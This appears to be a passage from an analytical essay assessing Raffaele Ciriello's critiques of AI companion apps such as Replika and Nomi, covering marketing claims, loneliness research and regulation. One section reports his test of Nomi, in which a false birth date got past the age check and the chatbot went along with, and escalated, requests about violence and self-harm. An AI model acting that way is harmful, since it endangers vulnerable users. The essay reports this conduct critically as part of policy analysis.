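Luka advertises Replika as "the AI companion who cares". Ciriello calls this deceptive, because the chatbot isn't conscious and so can't care about anyone. He and Chen add that Luka contradicts the slogan on its help page, where it tells users that Replika isn't sentient. A Replika spokesperson told Phiddian that the slogan was "not a claim of sentience or consciousness" and reflected the emotional support that many users report.

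The reply is fair but incomplete. Most of the users who grieved in 2023 seem to have known that they were talking to software, so the slogan probably had not fooled them into thinking it was conscious. But people also expect someone who cares about them to be there next week, and Luka could not honestly make that promise about a companion it might change overnight. Ciriello's complaint would be stronger if it focused on this implied promise.

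He is just as critical of the safety controls that Replika lists, which he calls "superficial, cosmetic fixes". They include a "Get Help" button that links to helplines or exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and a system that flags unsafe messages. He points out that Replika introduced them months after the Italian order. Bethanie Drake-Maples, who studies AI companions at Stanford, told Phiddian that the controls were a good example and that governments should require them of every app.

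Ciriello's timing is only partly right. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports that Replika was already referring users who mentioned suicide, depression or abuse to crisis lines in late 2021. His claim about age checks is better supported. The age-check system that Luka added after the Italian order still had several deficiencies when the company was fined in 2025, according to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros imposed*.

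### Gambling, and the users' share of the blame

In his October 2024 essay, Ciriello proposes treating the use of sexbots like gambling, as a behaviour where "the issue lies more with providers than users". He concludes that governments should regulate the companies, not their customers, but he doesn't specify which gambling rules he would copy.

The comparison with gambling works for products that companies build to keep people paying, but it works less well for Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023. A gambler who can no longer get into a casino may be miserable, but users who lose part of a companion app can also feel that their partner has become someone else, which has no close equivalent in gambling.

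Ciriello also puts some of the blame on users. He writes that there is "something vicious" about replacing a person with a totally submissive machine, and that early studies suggest narcissism is prevalent among users. The University of Sydney's copy of the essay doesn't name these studies, so readers can't tell whether the people studied were Replika subscribers or owners of sex dolls, or how researchers measured their narcissism.

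His later work also casts doubt on the narcissism remark. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) write that stereotypes of users as socially deficient "are not well supported by evidence" and warn against treating users as sick. They don't discuss narcissism specifically, but the remark has no source, so it shouldn't count in an argument about who is to blame.

### The dehumanAIsation hypothesis

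Ciriello also thinks companions may harm people who are happy with them. Ciriello and Chen's dehumanAIsation hypothesis is that the more people humanise AI, the more they risk dehumanising themselves. A companion offers emulated empathy, language that imitates concern without any feeling behind it. If people accept this as empathy, they may start to think of human empathy, too, as an output a machine can produce.

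That part of the hypothesis is a philosophical worry, and it is hard to say what would refute it. But Ciriello and Chen also make testable predictions. People who rely on AI for emotional support may become less tolerant of the imperfections of real relationships and lose emotional skills, and later generations may become less empathetic. If people use companions to replace human relationships, loneliness and alienation will probably increase.

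The idea goes back to a 2023 conference paper that Ciriello co-wrote with Chen, Koegel and colleagues. *Feels Like Empathy* critically reviews existing literature and describes a paradox in which humanising machines may dehumanise people. A literature review can produce such a hypothesis but can't test it.

### Evidence from users

The best-known evidence in favour of companions is the survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them wrote, without being asked about suicide, that Replika had stopped them from attempting it. About 63 percent of all participants reported at least one benefit, such as company, something like therapy or a positive change in their lives. Outside the group of thirty, 23 percent said that Replika had stimulated their contact with other people, 8 percent said that it had displaced that contact, and the rest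 reported neither.

Companies have emphasized this survey. The chief executive of Chai, a rival app, cited it to ABC News and said the data were "very clear" that AI makes people feel less alone. The data are less clear than that, partly because the researchers had no comparison group and can't say how the students would have fared without Replika. They recruited from a list of app users and paid $20 for a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes. People who had given up on the app were unlikely to fill it in, and the researchers themselves warn about selection bias. The Replika of late 2021 also relied partly on scripts written by clinical psychologists, so the results may not apply to today's companions. Even so, thirty unprompted accounts of this kind are a serious reason not to take companions away carelessly.

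Other users' accounts are similarly positive. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82 percent of companion users described only good effects on themselves, while 25 percent of non-users expected only good effects. Alaina Winters, a retired communications professor, signed up for Replika 13 months after her wife died and now talks to her AI husband, Lucas, for two hours a day. She told ABC News that he had shown her more empathy about her arthritis than anyone ever had. She had considered the risk of isolation and decided it was worth taking, and she was comfortable with a company providing her husband for profit. Her blog about him has brought her into contact with more people.

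But people can be satisfied with a companion that draws them away from others. Nan Gao, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, surveyed more than 200 users and found that 95 percent were satisfied or very satisfied, while 63 percent said they had become less interested in real-life relationships.

Newer research further supports Ciriello's worry about loneliness. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. It measured well-being with six questions on topics including life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored lower than people who used them for other purposes, by about as much as single people scored below those in relationships. The gap was wider among those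 who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. However, intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being.

People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but the chatbot didn't seem to make up for what they lacked. Unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion, and a survey taken at one moment can't rule this out. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore suggests cause and effect more strongly than the data justify.

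A follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the hypothesis. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Early use did not directly predict later well-being. But people who started out more engaged tended to stay that way, and those who were more engaged a year later spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. This is the displacement that Ciriello and Chen predicted, though the effects were very small, at two or three hundredths of a standard deviation. The researchers measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first.

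Chatbot support can both help and harm the same people. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt supported by a chatbot were less lonely at the next survey, but they also became more anxious about social interaction, which was associated with more loneliness later. Students with more support from real people benefited more and were harmed less.

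None of these studies measured whether people lose empathy or emotional skills, so this half of the hypothesis is untested. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report from a Stanford workshop co-organised with the AI company Anthropic, concludes that the overall effect is an open question. That seems right, since Ciriello has some evidence that companions displace human contact, but not enough to say that they make most users worse off.

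### Ciriello's remedies and the Nomi test

Ciriello and Chen want governments to ban exaggerated claims of "genuine empathy", fine the companies that make them and shut down repeat offenders. Ciriello told Phiddian that companies would build safer companions if they consulted vulnerable people, had protocols for users in crisis and advertised responsibly. He thinks Replika fails on several of these counts. He named Jaimee, an Australian app centred on women, as an example of better design, but added that it faced the "same commercial pressures".

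Ciriello's strongest case for intervention concerns Nomi, another companion app, rather than Replika. *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* describes how he tested Nomi after an anonymous tip in early 2025. He got past its age check with a false date of birth. The chatbot then went along with requests concerning serious violence and self-harm, and made some of them more extreme. He called on lawmakers to consider banning companions that foster emotional bonds without essential safeguards, such as detecting a mental health crisis and directing the user to professional help. He also wanted regulators to impose large fines on companies whose chatbots incite illegal acts.

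Nomi's developers replied that the app was for adults only and that Ciriello must have manipulated the chatbot. In August 2025 their chief executive told McLennan (2025), in *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm*, that an update had since dealt with many of the weaknesses. Ciriello was looking for harmful replies, so his test can't show how often ordinary users get them. But in March 2026 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reported that Nomi had no dedicated trust and safety staff and did not direct users to crisis support when they mentioned self-harm, problems the developers can hardly blame on one researcher's prompts.

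### Regulation that could cause the same grief

Ciriello wants stronger regulation, yet the grief he documented followed a regulator's order. He could answer that the Garante never told Luka to remove erotic roleplay and that the company chose its own response. This is true, but it only partly answers the objection, because companies under pressure from a regulator often do whatever is quickest, and a regulator can expect this.

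Some of his own remedies would also take companions away directly. Ciriello and Chen worry about users whose companion's maker closes, yet in the same essay they want governments to shut down repeat offenders. Those companies' users would lose their companions for good, which is worse than what most Replika users went through, and Ciriello and Chen offer no plan for them.

How serious this conflict is depends on what the regulator wants to stop. If a chatbot encourages violence, as in the Nomi case, the company should fix it without a transition period, even if that distresses some users. Roleplay between a paying adult and a chatbot is much less urgent, and Linthicum reports that participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how far companies should restrict it at all. The real problems at Replika were sexual messages to minors and to people who had not asked for them. Ciriello told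 McLennan about a student who wanted to practise English and received sexual advances from a chatbot. Age checks and a setting that left sexual talk off by default would have addressed both problems while leaving it available to adults who wanted it.

Where there is time, notice would help. Fraser and colleagues write that regulators and providers should introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice, and they criticise companion companies for making major changes abruptly and without consulting users. They make this recommendation in a discussion of age limits, where the worry is about children losing chatbots they rely on, but the reasoning applies to adults as well. They also recognise the emotional loss that followed changes to ChatGPT as a "secondary harm" and say that Replika's change had a similar result. (They describe that change as an attempt to deal with overdependency,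 which is a different motive from the fear of regulators that Ciriello gave in 2024.)

Ciriello proposes notice, gradual change and consultation, the first two jointly with his co-authors. He also proposes crisis protocols for users in distress generally, but doesn't say what companies owe people whose companions they are about to alter. The idea of a well-designed ending comes from Knox and colleagues, and the option of returning to the old version comes from Luka's restoration and the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. Such measures could probably have spared Replika's users the shock and confusion of February 2023, but they would have done less for someone who didn't want a companion without the romance.

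Fraser and colleagues also propose a general duty of care, under which companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. They want it because rules aimed at specific risks leave the company's power over its users untouched. They don't apply the duty to the 2023 episode, but it could cover that too. A company would breach it by letting a chatbot encourage self-harm, and perhaps also by removing a companion's affection overnight, since the Replika case made users' grief foreseeable.

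The proposal's weakness is its vagueness. Companies would want to know in advance what they were liable for, and Fraser and colleagues note that similar pressure in Britain turned a planned broad duty for online platforms into fairly specific rules. They leave the details of their own proposal to future work.

### The law since 2023

In April 2025, Italy's Garante fined Luka €5 million for broadly the same data protection failings it had named in its 2023 order. The regulator also ordered the company to comply and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. A note on the Garante's announcement mentions a pending legal challenge to the decision. The fine did nothing for the users who had lost their companions, because it was based on European data protection law, which isn't about that kind of harm.

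In June 2025 Ciriello called a California bill on companion chatbots "promising", and the state enacted it later that year as SB 243. According to Fraser and colleagues, the law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and to remind children regularly. Companies must also have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and report on it every year. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for damages. New York has a similar law, which requires companies to remind all users every three hours.

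The crisis protocols are close to what Ciriello asked for. The reminders would have made little difference to Replika's users in 2023, who mostly seem to have known they were talking to an AI. None of the provisions described requires a company to warn users before it changes a companion.

In August 2025 Ciriello told McLennan that Australia, his own country, should have laws on deceptive advertising, crisis protocols, addictive game-like features, privacy and the impersonation of people without their consent, but he doubted this would happen "in the next 10, 20 years". Some of these measures arrived seven months later, when new industry codes came into force on 9 March 2026, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The codes require companion chatbots to keep sexually explicit and other unsuitable material from children and to offer crisis information. Companies that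 disobey a direction to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Ciriello was too pessimistic about crisis protocols, but he may still be right about advertising, because the codes don't cover slogans like Replika's. Fraser and colleagues consider Australia's approach the most balanced of those they compare, and disclose that Ciriello holds an honorary advisory role with the regulator that enforces it.

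Companies have changed their services under this pressure. After eSafety sent formal questions to four of them in October 2025, Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s, and Chub AI withdrew from the country. Chai ended free chats, so users who can't afford a subscription lose their companions, one of the situations Ciriello and Chen had worried about. eSafety welcomed these steps because of the safety gaps it had found, but didn't mention any notice or support for the users who were cut off in its announcement.
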